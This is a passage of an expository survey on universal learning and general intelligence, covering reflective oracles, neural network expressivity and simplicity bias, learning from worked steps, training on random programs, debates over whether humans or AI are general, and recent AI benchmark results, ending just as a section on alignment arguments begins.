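Suppose a program asks an oracle whether it will output 1 with probability above 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. A definite yes or no would be wrong. If the oracle says yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability 1/2, which is exactly the threshold, so the random answer is consistent. *Embedded Agency* (2019) explains how this randomness avoids the paradoxes that normally arise when a machine answers questions about itself.

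An agent can use the oracle to find out which of its actions has the higher expected reward. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) considers all environments that programs with a reflective oracle can generate, and proves that the Bayesian agent for this class is itself such a program. The agent's hypotheses therefore include environments that contain other agents of the same kind.

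Some reflective oracles are limit-computable, so a program can approximate the agent's behaviour. Wyeth and Hutter consider this a better result than any known for AIXI. They add that the agent still has unlimited computing power, so it is unclear what the theory implies about self-improving agents.

Including the truth among the hypotheses doesn't make a Bayesian agent explore, so the earlier problem remains. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) extends the results to all computable games in which players move in turn, and uses Thompson sampling for games whose rules the players don't know.

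### Agents that predict themselves

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) goes further in removing the boundary between agent and environment. Each of the agent's hypotheses is a whole universe that contains the agent, and the agent predicts its own actions as well as its percepts. Reflective oracles allow its hypotheses to include all computable universes as well as universes with other agents of its kind.

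Such an agent can treat its own choice as evidence about what similar agents will do. Suppose two copies of an agent play a prisoner's dilemma in which each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and a lone cooperator gets 0. If the agent is 90 per cent sure its copy will make the same choice, it expects 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 from cooperating and 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.4 from defecting. AIXI treats its action as independent of the copy's simultaneous choice, so it expects more from defecting, however likely it thinks the copy is to cooperate.

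Meulemans and colleagues argue that a simplicity prior naturally leads to this kind of reasoning, because a universe with two similar agents has a shorter program than one with two unrelated agents. Philosophers still disagree about whether cooperating is rational when one's choice has no causal effect on the other player.

The paper also proves that these agents converge to approximate equilibria in which each agent's policy is nearly the best according to its own beliefs. The policy may not actually be the best, because the agent's beliefs about actions it never takes can stay wrong.

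Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced in 2020, is a different response to the failure of realizability. Its hypotheses can be incomplete, such as the hypothesis that every second bit is 0, with no claim about the other bits. This hypothesis can be true even if the other bits come from a source too complex for the agent to model. Formally, such a hypothesis is a set of probability distributions, and the agent chooses the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward over the set. If the set consists of Hutter's two irreversible environments, the best policy is to toss a coin, which guarantees an expected reward of half the maximum.

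## What neural networks can represent, learn and prefer

Unlike most of the learners discussed so far, neural networks are built and used in practice. Three different claims make them sound universal: they can represent almost any function, gradient training can in principle match any efficient learning algorithm, and networks seem to favour simple functions, as Solomonoff induction does. Each claim has good support, but none implies the others.

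A neural network consists of simple units in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers (weights), adds the results, and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the sum. One common function, ReLU, leaves positive sums unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Training usually starts from random weights and uses gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the loss fastest. Stochastic gradient descent estimates this direction from one example or a small batch at a time.

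### What a network can represent

A network with one layer of units between its inputs and output can approximate any continuous function on a closed, bounded region as closely as we like, if the layer is large enough. George Cybenko and others proved this result, the universal approximation theorem, in 1989, and later researchers extended it to ReLU units. With a single input, each ReLU unit adds one bend to the network's graph. Fifty units can trace any chain of fifty straight segments, and so stay within 0.01 of any curve over the inputs from 0 to 1 whose slope is never steeper than 1. With ten inputs, dividing each input's range into fifty parts gives a grid of about 10¹⁷ cells. A sufficiently accurate network always exists, but it may be far too large to build, and the theorem gives no method for finding its weights from data.

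Functions that efficient programs can compute need much smaller networks. Abbe and Sandon (2020) note in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* that if a program computes a yes-or-no answer in T steps, a network with on the order of T² units can compute it too. For a 1,000-step program, this is about a million units, ignoring constant factors. But a program that handles inputs of any length would need a separate network for each length.

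A system is Turing complete if it can carry out any computation that a universal Turing machine can. Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag proved in 1992 that recurrent networks, which read one item at a time and carry their units' values over to the next step, can be Turing complete. Such a network can store a whole memory in the digits of one number. If the memory contains 1011, a unit can hold 0.1011, and dividing by ten and adding 0.1 puts another 1 at the front. The method requires numbers with unlimited digits. A network of 1,000 units with 16 bits each has at most 2¹⁶⁰⁰⁰ states, so it is a finite machine, like any real computer.

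Transformers, the networks behind most language models, pass the tokens in their context (words, parts of words or other symbols) through a fixed number of layers, then predict the next token. Malach (2023), in *Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners*, mentions several proofs that transformers can emulate any Turing machine if they include a recurrent part or run inside a loop. The loop must be able to run as long as the computation needs, and its memory must be able to keep growing.

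Without a loop, a fixed transformer performs on the order of n² operations to read n tokens. Some problems that a program can solve in n³ steps can't be solved in n² steps, so no such transformer can solve them in a single token. Writing out intermediate tokens (chain of thought) gives the model more steps, but its context is still finite. If there are k possible tokens and the context holds n of them, a model that always picks the most probable token has at most kⁿ different contexts, so it must eventually stop or repeat itself forever.

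Goldblum and colleagues conclude that transformers are not Turing complete even with chain of thought. They add that transformers' fixed amount of computation prevents them from implementing many short algorithms that would generalise well, and cite evidence that transformers learn shortcuts instead. An external memory, such as files the model can read and write, would relax the limit on context.

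### A network that can learn whatever any efficient learner can

Anyone who already knows a function can set a network's weights by hand to compute it, so Abbe and Sandon ask about unknown functions. They prove that if some polynomial-time algorithm can predict new labels with a given accuracy after seeing polynomially many examples, then stochastic gradient descent, using one example per step, can train some polynomial-size network to nearly the same accuracy. The gap vanishes as the inputs get longer.

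The network's starting weights do not depend on the function to be learned, and a program can compute them in polynomial time. For any exponent c, a single network can learn every problem that some algorithm can learn from at most nᶜ examples with at most nᶜ steps per example, where n is the length of the input. We must fix c before choosing the network, just as we had to fix a limit before choosing a computable predictor to compete with a limited class of predictors.

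The proof builds a computer out of the network. Some weights serve as memory, and each training step stores bits by changing those weights, while the rest of the network computes the emulated algorithm's next step. The universality therefore comes from the design of the network and its starting weights. Someone who has the algorithm could run it directly, and Abbe and Sandon agree that there may be no practical reason to use the network instead. Their theorem does establish that any proof of deep learning's limits needs some further assumption, such as random starting weights or noise during training.

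They also prove a limit of this kind for parity rules, which output 1 if an odd number of some chosen bits are 1. This time each step uses the gradient averaged over all possible examples, plus a little random noise. For large enough n, no polynomial-size network can learn parity in fewer than 2^(n/10) steps, whatever its starting weights, even if the noise variance is only 2^(−n/10). The theorem also assumes generous limits on the learning rate and the size of the gradients. If 1,000 bits are enough for it to apply, learning parity takes at least about 10³⁰ steps.

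Gradient descent improves a network by finding which small changes make its answers agree better with the labels. But any two different parity rules agree on exactly half of all inputs, so finding a wrong rule gives no hint of the right one. For any yes-or-no function the network computes, the squared correlations with the 2ⁿ parity rules add up to 1, so they average 2^(−n), a signal so small that a tiny amount of noise hides it. A single labelled example is more informative than such a signal because it gives a complete linear equation, which the hand-built network can store and later solve.

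Ordinary training with single examples or small batches also struggles with parity when the starting weights are random. *Provable limitations of deep learning* (Abbe and Sandon, 2018) reports an experiment on 13 × 13 grids whose squares were black or white with equal probability. The label depended on whether the number of black squares was even or odd. A network with three hidden layers of 128 units learned to label its 1,000 training images correctly but did no better than chance on new ones. A learner that solved linear equations would almost certainly find the rule from about 180 images, even without knowing which squares affected the label.

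Recognizing objects in photographs is probably much easier to learn than parity. The objects in a picture are related to whether the scene is outdoors, which is related to whether the top left pixel is sky blue. A random network is likely to compute something slightly correlated with that pixel, and gradient descent can start from that correlation.

### Learning from worked steps

Malach changes the training data instead of the network. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no learner can efficiently learn every efficiently computable function from inputs and final answers alone. Malach proves that very simple next-token predictors can efficiently learn all of these functions if the training text also contains the intermediate steps.

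The simplest example is deciding whether exactly one of two bits, a and b, is 1. A linear rule outputs 1 when a weighted sum of the bits reaches some threshold, and no linear rule gets all four cases right. The threshold would have to be positive, because the answer for two 0s is 0, and each weight would have to reach it alone. The two weights together would then exceed it, giving the wrong answer for two 1s. A predictor can solve the problem with two linear rules if it first writes down a token c, which is 1 if a + b is at least 2 and 0 otherwise. It then outputs 1 if a + b − 2c is at least 1, which is correct in all four cases.

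Any program that runs in a given time can be broken down into a polynomial number of linear threshold rules, each of which uses the results of earlier ones. If the training text shows all the results in order, learning the program only requires learning one linear rule per token, which is easy. Errors can accumulate across steps, so to keep the overall error to at most 5 per cent over 1,000 steps, Malach's proof requires an error of at most 0.005 per cent at each step.

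Whoever writes the training text must already be able to carry out the computation, so the difficulty now lies in producing the data. Malach acknowledges that such text may be expensive or impossible to get, and proposes counting the necessary intermediate tokens as a resource that learning requires, which he calls length complexity. Linear predictors can learn parity over n bits with on the order of log n intermediate tokens.

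More complex predictors can sometimes use fewer steps, but they are harder to train. Suppose each token may be the parity of up to k earlier bits. For a parity rule over 100 bits, k = 2 requires up to 99 tokens, and the first token has about 5,000 possible pairs of input bits. With k = 10, eleven tokens are enough, but the first has about 17 trillion possible sets of ten input bits. Gradient methods have no good way to search that many sets, for the same reason that they struggle with parity in general.

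Malach also tested the idea on multiplication of two four-digit numbers. A network with 775 million weights, without a transformer's attention layers, trained on text that spelled out every step and got 96.9 per cent of new products exactly right. GPT-4, without this special training, got 5.3 per cent right in 2023. Good training text can therefore make up for a simple design. *Position* (2025), a paper about compositional sparsity, derives Malach's theorem from the idea that an efficient computation breaks down into many small functions, each with only a few inputs. The predictor then only has to learn one small function at a time.

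### Random networks favour simple functions

These theorems do not determine which function an ordinary network will learn when many fit the data. One way to investigate this is to give a network random weights and see which function it computes before training. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) describes this experiment for networks with seven yes-or-no inputs and two hidden layers of 40 units each. The inputs have 128 possible combinations, so there are 2¹²⁸ possible yes-or-no functions, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. Every function that appeared frequently had low Lempel–Ziv complexity, a measure based on how well a common type of compression shortens the list of 128 outputs. Trained networks also made more errors on new cases when the target function was more complex.

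Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor*, study how strong this bias toward simple functions has to be. Their 2023 preprint includes ten-layer networks and 100 million random draws of the weights. If all functions were equally likely, the chance of seeing any function twice in that many draws would be less than one in 10²², yet simple functions appeared repeatedly.

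A weak preference for simplicity would make little difference, because complex functions far outnumber simple ones. Roughly 2^K functions have a complexity of K bits. If each has a probability proportional to 2^(−K), every level of complexity gets about the same total probability, and simple functions have a real chance of being drawn. If the probabilities fall only as fast as 2^(−K/2), the total for level K grows as 2^(K/2), and nearly all the functions drawn are complex.

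Mingard and colleagues find that ordinary networks' bias toward simple functions is strong enough to cancel the growth in the number of functions as complexity increases. Drawing the weights from a wider range can weaken this bias by making some networks chaotic, meaning that small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer. In these networks, any given simple function is still more likely than any given complex one, but most draws produce complex functions.

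They treat the random draws as a Bayesian prior and combine it with an estimate of how well functions of different complexity fit the training data. The result accurately predicts which functions stochastic gradient descent finds. So for these small problems, much of a trained network's inductive bias is present in its design and random starting weights.

### Tables, number sequences and language models

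Goldblum and colleagues looked for the same preference in larger networks. They turned each row of data tables on subjects such as airline delays and advertising clicks into an image with one pixel per feature, then trained a small image-recognition network on these images. Such networks are designed on the assumption that neighbouring pixels are related, which is not true of neighbouring columns in a table. The network still predicted the labels well, and its trained weights had a short enough description for a description-length bound to guarantee most of that performance.

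They also tested whether the 2020 language model GPT-3 favours simple number sequences. They generated the sequences from formulas combining the number 2 and the position i by addition, multiplication and whole-number division. For example, (2 + i) × i begins 0, 3, 8, 15. They measured a sequence's complexity by the length of the shortest such formula that produces it. As complexity rose, the probability GPT-3 gave to a sequence fell roughly exponentially, much as in the Solomonoff prior. The largest version of GPT-3 gave simple sequences more probability than the smallest did.

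GPT-3 could have learned this preference from its training text, so Goldblum and colleagues repeated the test with GPT-2 models that had random weights. They measured a binary sequence's complexity by the length of the shortest pattern that produces it when repeated. The random models produced simple ten-bit sequences far more often than complex ones. For 100-bit sequences, fair coin flips gave an average complexity of 98.36, and the models gave the following averages.

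| GPT-2 model | Random weights | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 98.00 | 60.81 |
| Medium | 97.99 | 48.41 |
| Large | 98.00 | 46.34 |

With 100,000 sequences per model, the difference between 98.36 and 98.00 is statistically beyond doubt, but it is less than half a per cent, whereas training lowered the average by 38 to 53 per cent. On this measure, nearly all of GPT-2's preference for simple sequences therefore comes from its training data. Random models can still make very repetitive sequences many times more likely, but there are so few of these sequences that the average barely changes.

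A preference for simplicity can also help one learner work with both small and large datasets. GoogLeNet, a small image network, classified 93.8 per cent of images correctly on CIFAR-10, a small dataset, but 69.8 per cent on the much larger ImageNet. ViT, a larger network, scored 72.0 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 81.1 per cent on ImageNet. Goldblum and colleagues averaged the two networks' outputs, with a penalty for relying on the larger one, and the combination scored 93.9 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 81.1 per cent on ImageNet. On a third dataset, CIFAR-100, the combination scored about three percentage points lower than GoogLeNet alone.

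### Training on random programs

If training data supply so much of the bias, the right data might teach a network Solomonoff induction. Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues tried this in *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024) by training networks on the output of random programs.

The method relies on the fact that a network minimises its average log loss by matching the conditional probabilities in its training data. Suppose half of the training sequences are all 1s and the other half are fair coin flips. Eight in nine of the sequences that begin with 111 come from the all-1s half, and about 94 per cent of all sequences that begin with 111 continue with another 1. To minimise its average log loss, the network must therefore forecast a 1 with 94 per cent probability after 111, as a Bayesian mixture of the two hypotheses would. If the sequences come from random programs on a universal machine,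 the ideal network computes the Solomonoff prior's forecasts.

Programs can run forever, so Grau-Moya and colleagues stopped each one after 1,000 steps and kept at most 256 symbols of output. Their machine had seven instructions and 200 memory cells. They trained five types of network in three sizes, each on 64 million sequences. Larger networks generally did better, and sequences from longer programs were harder to predict. All the networks had a lower loss than a rough upper limit on the loss of Solomonoff induction, which the researchers calculated from the programs' lengths.

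The largest transformer matched the best possible predictor when trained on a simple class of sources, in which the probability of each bit depends on a limited number of bits before it. The same comparison could not be made with Solomonoff induction, because no exact Solomonoff forecasts were available.

Networks trained on random programs also did slightly better than chance on other tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing strings. When the test sequences were 1,024 symbols long instead of 256, the transformers failed, even on the simpler sources. The LSTM, an older recurrent design, did best. A learner that had found the underlying programs would have had no trouble with the longer sequences. Grau-Moya and colleagues say they cannot guarantee that their networks imitate the universality of Solomonoff induction, and their convergence proof assumes that the network can represent the ideal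 predictor and that training finds it.

*Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (Li and Teng, 2026) analyzes networks trained to be close to the ideal mixture, without assuming that they reach it. Let η be the network's expected extra log loss in bits, compared with the mixture, over a whole sequence from the training distribution. Averaged over sources by prior weight, the network's total squared error exceeds the mixture's by at most about 0.69η. For a single source with weight w, the tight bound on the excess is on the order of η/w. Under the Solomonoff prior, w shrinks exponentially with the length of the source's program.

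For example, take a sequence whose opening has a probability of one in a billion under the mixture. Suppose a network predicts exactly as the mixture does, except that after this opening it predicts fifty-fifty for the next ten million bits. This adds at most one bit of loss at each of those steps, but because the opening is so rare, the expected added loss is at most 0.01 bits. On a source that always produces this sequence, the same network makes ten million useless forecasts. An excellent average score is therefore weak evidence of good performance on rare sources, though the theorem shows only that such failures are possible, and trained networks may fail less severely.

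The choice of universal machine also matters more for approximate predictors. If programs for one machine are at most c bits longer or shorter on another, switching from the first machine's prior to the second's can multiply the effect of η in Li and Teng's bound by up to 4ᶜ, which is about a million when c is 10. As a remedy, Li and Teng suggest including more of the important rare problems in the training data. If a family of problems makes up 1 per cent of the data, imperfect training adds an error of at most the order of 100η on that family, however rare it was before.

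### Is the preference for simplicity universal?

Sterkenburg accepts that Mingard and colleagues' results are interesting and may be important, but objects to treating the bias they found as a stand-in for a universal preference for simplicity. Every predictor favours data that are short in some code, so a resemblance to Lempel–Ziv compression shows only which code a network's bias is close to. We still have to ask what kinds of data suit that bias. Mingard and colleagues report similar results with other complexity measures, which makes the finding more robust but does not answer the objection, because those measures are also particular codes or statistics.

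Parity is evidence for Sterkenburg's view. A very short program can count black squares and check whether the total is odd, but an ordinary network does not learn this rule from 1,000 examples. Nor does it learn the rule that generates a good cipher's output, although that program is short even with the key included. Networks therefore favour some short programs much more than others, whereas Solomonoff induction, which has unlimited computing time, gives equal weight to programs of equal length.

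Goldblum and colleagues' main claim can survive this objection because it concerns the data that people actually have. They used an ordinary compression program to reduce a large collection of Amazon reviews to 393 megabytes, but the same program needed 837 megabytes after they shuffled the data. For a collection of recorded speech, the figures were 8.4 and 9.7 gigabytes. Such data contain patterns, unlike the labellings that dominate the uniform average in Wolpert's theorem.

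Compressibility alone does not show that different datasets share the same structure, since reviews and speech could be compressible for unrelated reasons. The image network that learned from tables is better evidence, because its designers built it for a different kind of data. But public datasets are a selected sample, because people rarely publish tables in which no column predicts another, and they tend to keep working on problems where existing methods have made some progress. Goldblum and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot be sure their observations hold for all datasets, and that no mathematical proof could settle this.

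## Whether humans and AI systems are general

On a podcast in December 2025, Yann LeCun dismissed general intelligence, and especially the idea that people have it. He said that human intelligence is highly specialised and that its generality is "simply an illusion". According to The Decoder, he gave the example of chess, which people play badly compared with machines because they can't search through moves fast enough or hold enough positions in memory.

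Demis Hassabis replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system must specialise somewhat in the kind of data it learns from. But he argued that the architecture of a general system can in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data, and that brains and AI foundation models are "approximate Turing Machines". He agreed that the chess champion Magnus Carlsen has limited memory and time, but was more impressed that people had invented chess, along with science and the Boeing 747, using brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

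### The case against general intelligence

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), which LeCun co-authored, develops his position.

1. No learning algorithm works best on every problem, by the no-free-lunch theorem.
2. Resources are finite. A system that spreads a fixed amount of energy over infinitely many tasks has almost none for each, so a system that concentrates on a few tasks will beat it on those.
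3. An intelligence that performs well on everything computable is therefore infeasible.
4. People are no exception. They are good at what mattered for survival, such as moving around and seeing, and they feel general only because they can't perceive their own blind spots.

They conclude that researchers should stop aiming for artificial general intelligence (AGI). They propose instead superhuman adaptable intelligence, a system that can learn to outperform people at anything people do and can also learn useful tasks that people can't. They would measure it by how fast it learns new skills.

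### Not the best, but good at a lot

The first premise is true, but it is about being the best learner for a problem. A learner can fall short of the best on every problem and still come close on a great many. For example, if a Bayesian mixture gives equal weight to a thousand specialised forecasters, its total log loss is at most ten bits more than that of the best forecaster, however long the data sequence is.

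The second premise matters here because the mixture has to run all thousand forecasters, so breadth takes computing time. But the energy for every task falls to zero only if a system divides its energy equally among infinitely many tasks. Levin's universal search works on infinitely many programs and gives each a positive share of its time. A learner can also wait until a task comes up before using much energy on it, and tasks overlap, since most jobs involve reading and arithmetic.

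Goldfeder and colleagues accept that learning several tasks together can help when the tasks share structure, but point out that it can hurt when they compete for the same capacity. How often each happens is an empirical question, and the answer doesn't follow from the theorem.

In their example, an AI that folds both proteins and laundry will not match a protein specialist at folding proteins unless it has specialised parts. Some large models contain many separate sets of weights and send each input to only a few of them. But if that counts as specialisation, a single system could excel at every useful task without contradicting the claim.

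The fourth premise relies partly on Goldfeder and colleagues' argument that people can represent only an infinitesimal fraction of all possible functions. This is correct, but it is equally true of a worm and of any machine that anyone could build. A typical labelling of objects described by 300 yes-or-no features would take about 10⁹⁰ bits to write down, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Nearly all these labellings are also patternless, so no learner could work them out from a sample. The fraction of functions that a system can represent is therefore almost useless as a measure of how broad its abilities are.

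The no-free-lunch results concern learning as well as performance, so they would also apply to the alternative that Goldfeder and colleagues propose if it covered all tasks. It avoids them by covering only tasks that people can do or that have utility, a term Goldfeder and colleagues leave undefined. A similar restriction would make many definitions of AGI feasible, but they reject several such definitions because a limited set of tasks isn't "general". This objection is about the word, though they reply that words matter when they name the goal of an entire field.

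### From computing to learning

The comparison with Turing machines is about computing, which is much easier to achieve than learning. A new laptop with unlimited storage could run any program, but it has learned nothing.

Goldfeder and colleagues reply to Hassabis that even if brains are roughly Turing complete, people have finite memory, time and attention, so they can handle only a tiny share of possible problems. Hassabis was talking about what is possible in theory, but his claim also has a theoretical problem.

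Taken literally, the claim is that one learner can learn every computable pattern if it gets enough data. Putnam's argument rules this out for any learner that a program could imitate, because such a learner will never stop making mistakes on some computable sequence, however much time, memory or data it has. If brains and foundation models are approximate Turing machines, programs can imitate them, so the argument applies to them.

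A weaker claim is true. For every computable task, some data would enable a person or a model to do it, given enough time and memory, because the data could include complete instructions. In that case, somebody else must already know how to do the task, as with the worked steps in Malach's theorem.

Claims between these two need a limit on resources, such as the time it takes to compute the patterns. Even then, learning can be impractical. For example, the data determine the answer for noisy parity rules, but nobody knows a fast way to find it.

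Hassabis's historical examples are better evidence for human breadth than the comparison with Turing machines. Goldfeder and colleagues hold that people adapt well only within the range of tasks they evolved to address. That range has to be very wide if it includes calculus and aircraft design, which no ancestor needed. But the historical record is a biased sample, because it mostly lists things people managed to do.

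### Universal explainers

In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch makes the stronger claim that people are universal explainers, able to explain anything that can be explained, and that a true AI would be one too. Being able to run any computation is not enough to make a system a universal explainer. For example, a child can follow rules for manipulating logical symbols without knowing what they are for.

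The host of the Dwarkesh Podcast objected that many people can't explain quantum computing. Deutsch replied that brain damage can be a hardware problem, but that if 24 per cent of the population can't do something, the cause is "definitely software".

The closest formal counterpart to Deutsch's universal explainer is Gold's standard, which is met when a learner eventually settles on a correct program for a sequence. No computable learner can do this for every computable sequence. Deutsch thinks a program could be a universal explainer, so he needs a different standard.

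Deutsch rejects the idea that explanations come from data. In The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*, he describes science as seeing a problem, guessing at explanations, and then criticising and testing them. But a program that guesses and criticises still turns observations into hypotheses, so Gold's theorem applies to it. Putnam's own method of testing proposed hypotheses ran into the same difficulty, because something has to supply the hypotheses.

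Deutsch could mean instead that for each explanation, some combination of teaching, notes and time would enable a person to understand it. This fits his remark about software, and Gold's theorem doesn't contradict it, because the combination can differ for each explanation. But this claim is very hard to test, because Deutsch can attribute any failure to missing software, and people can't list the explanations they are unable to think of.

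### Efficiency in acquiring skills

François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defines intelligence by how efficiently a system learns rather than by how much it can do. Goldfeder and colleagues quote its definition as "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", with respect to priors, experience and generalisation difficulty. Priors are everything built into the system, experience is the practice it gets, and generalisation difficulty is roughly how far the tasks go beyond that practice.

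Suppose two programs reach the same level of skill at an unfamiliar card game, one after 50 hands and the other after five million. They would do equally well in a tournament, but the first is more intelligent by Chollet's measure. A third program with the winning strategy built in would score low on that measure.

The Legg–Hutter score does not distinguish between built-in and learned skill. A long enough lookup table of AIXI's actions scores almost as well as AIXI, but it would have almost no intelligence on Chollet's measure because all its skill was built in.

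Chollet calls human intelligence general only in a limited sense. Goldfeder and colleagues consider this a contradiction in terms, but no learner can be efficient over all tasks, so a usable measure has to state its scope. They also describe their own definition as most similar to Chollet's. Measuring priors is a harder problem. A trained language model has processed far more text than any person could read, while a newborn has inherited the results of a very long evolution. Program length could serve as a common unit, but it depends on the choice of universal machine.

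### One scale for everything

Genewein and colleagues put AGI, superintelligence and AIXI on a single continuum, the Legg–Hutter score. By AGI they mean a system at about the median human level on most cognitive tasks. Their superintelligence would reliably outperform, in virtually every area of human activity, tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years with 2010 technology. It would also be perhaps ten times faster. AIXI is at the top of the scale by definition.

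AIXI is a learning algorithm, so the comparison is either between AIXI and a model's architecture and training method, or between the trained model and AIXI given the same training data. A large transformer may still beat AIXI on a narrow set of benchmarks. As the set grows towards all computable tasks, with simpler tasks weighted more, AIXI eventually overtakes any more specialised method.

Genewein and colleagues don't use the score literally, which is wise because it gives very little weight to complex environments. An environment whose shortest program has 1,000 bits gets a weight of 2^(−1000), or about 10^(−301). A trillion such environments could change an agent's score by at most about 10^(−289). If the tasks in human professions involve programs at least that long, an agent could master a trillion of them with no visible effect on its score.

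They suggest that one could give more weight to tasks of human interest, for instance by choosing a different universal machine. But Leike and Hutter proved that this choice can bring any computable policy close to the top of the scale, so the order of systems depends on a choice that the theory doesn't determine.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, reject any single scale of intelligence. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and argue that any way of listing and weighting all the possible goals and environments is arbitrary. Two equally reasonable models might give the same system very different scores. They also consider "human-level" a poor standard, because people keep revising it and it favours what humans happen to do well.

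Which of two systems ranks higher can depend on the scoring method, even within a single test. Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2* lists two kinds of score for AA-Briefcase, a benchmark of knowledge work. When graders use a fixed list of criteria, Fable 5.2 beats another Anthropic model, Opus 5.5, by 66.1 per cent to 61.2 per cent. On an Elo rating, the kind chess players use, Opus 5.5 leads by 1800 to 1785.

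If one system does at least as well as another on every task, it ranks at least as high however we weight the tasks. This can help us rank systems over a limited list of tasks, but not over all computable environments. Every policy is Pareto optimal over that full set, so if two policies earn different rewards, each does better than the other in some environment. A system that met Genewein and colleagues' definition of superintelligence would rank above people on almost any weighting of human tasks.

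Chilson and Schwitzgebel's objection therefore applies more strongly to claims that today's models are above or below human level, because the models are better than humans at some tasks and worse at others. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI systems to keep this mixed profile, which they call "strange intelligence".

### Easy questions

The benchmark *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026) measures how uneven the profile is. It has 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. Kelly and colleagues asked 18 models each question six times, and used the results to estimate how often a model would answer all four variants correctly four times each, which means 16 correct answers in a row.

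| Model | One attempt | All 16 attempts | All 16, maths and algorithms | All 16, vision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 98.3% | 90.2% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 97.5% | 69.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 83.3% | 62.4% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% | 46.5% | 4.1% |

Mistakes in visual perception account for 73 per cent of the wrong answers, and longer reasoning does little to prevent them. When Gemini 4 Carbon reasons at length instead of briefly, its score for all 16 attempts rises from 55.1 to 97.5 per cent on maths and algorithms, but only from 66.8 to 69.9 per cent on vision.

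Kelly and colleagues conclude that leading models rarely fail these tasks for lack of ability, because they nearly always get at least one of the 16 answers right, but that is a lenient test. GPT-6.2 Astra gets about 2.2 per cent of single answers wrong and would miss all four attempts on about 2.1 per cent of questions, so its few errors seem to come from questions it consistently gets wrong rather than from occasional lapses. Across all 18 models, consistent and occasional failures contribute about equally to the shortfall.

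People and models find different questions hard. On the first version of the question set, human accuracy was lowest in maths and algorithms (76 per cent) and highest in vision (84 per cent). On the final set, the models were most accurate in maths and algorithms and least accurate in vision. When a question asked about an event that never happened, three of four people named a real treaty.

The design favours people, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one model had failed and families where at least three of four people had solved the original question. Even so, individual people got 90.8 per cent of the original questions right, less than the best models scored on a single attempt. Kelly and colleagues did not measure whether people could answer 16 times in a row without a mistake. If errors were independent, a person with a 90.8 per cent success rate would do so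 only about a fifth of the time.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel warn against inferring too much from failures like these. People fall for optical illusions, and nobody concludes that they lack general intelligence. By the same reasoning, a high IQ score is weak evidence of a model's other abilities, because the link between such tests and wider competence comes from studies of people.

### Paid work

The Remote Labor Index covers longer and more varied tasks. It consists of 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields, including architecture, animation and data analysis, according to *AI打工大排行* (2026) from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours. Human judges compare the AI's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version.

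The best system completed 2.5 per cent of the projects in October 2025, and Claude Fable 5 completed 16.1 per cent by July 2026. In Anthropic's table, Fable 5.2 now scores 41.3 per cent, compared with 21.3 for Opus 5.5 and 20.8 for GPT-6 Astra. Some of the progress comes from how the models were run. In the July round, a second agent criticised the work and sent it back for corrections, and Fable 5 had a budget of up to $150 per project while other models had $50.

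The same table has results relevant to the example of proteins and laundry. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1 per cent on designing proteins that bind to a target, up from 79.1 for its predecessor. Fable 5.2 scored 64.9 per cent on simulated robotics, up from 27.6. The table doesn't include specialised protein or robotics systems, which might do better. But one model improved at both tasks, so any competition between them was too weak to prevent this.

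Models with high scores still fail clearly at some tasks. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tests six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two models at the top of Epoch's capabilities index. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the researcher Ethan Mollick calls Fable 5.2 "jagged AGI".

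Such scores support only limited generalisation. If the 240 projects were a random sample of some kind of work, a score of 41.3 per cent would put the true success rate between about 35 and 48 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. The projects all come from one freelance platform, so the estimate doesn't extend to nursing or plumbing, let alone to all computable tasks. No finite set of tests can establish success on an infinite class of problems, though one repeatable failure would refute a claim of success on all of them. Few people make that claim about any current system.

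These benchmarks also measure trained models, whereas the theorems are about learners. A model's weights normally stay fixed while people use it. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity in the foothills of the singularity*, Oriol Vinyals, who co-leads Google's Gemini programme, lists learning from experience among the abilities models still lack. A direct test of breadth in learning would be to train the same architecture on unfamiliar kinds of data and measure how much data it needed. Grau-Moya and colleagues' experiment with random programs came close to this, though their transformers failed on longer sequences.

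## Alignment arguments that assume a universal learner

AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. Researchers often approach it by asking what an ideal learner such as AIXI would do, because its behavior follows from its definition. But a conclusion that depends on unlimited computing power or an unlimited range of hypotheses may not apply to any system people can build.

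### Agents inside the Solomonoff prior

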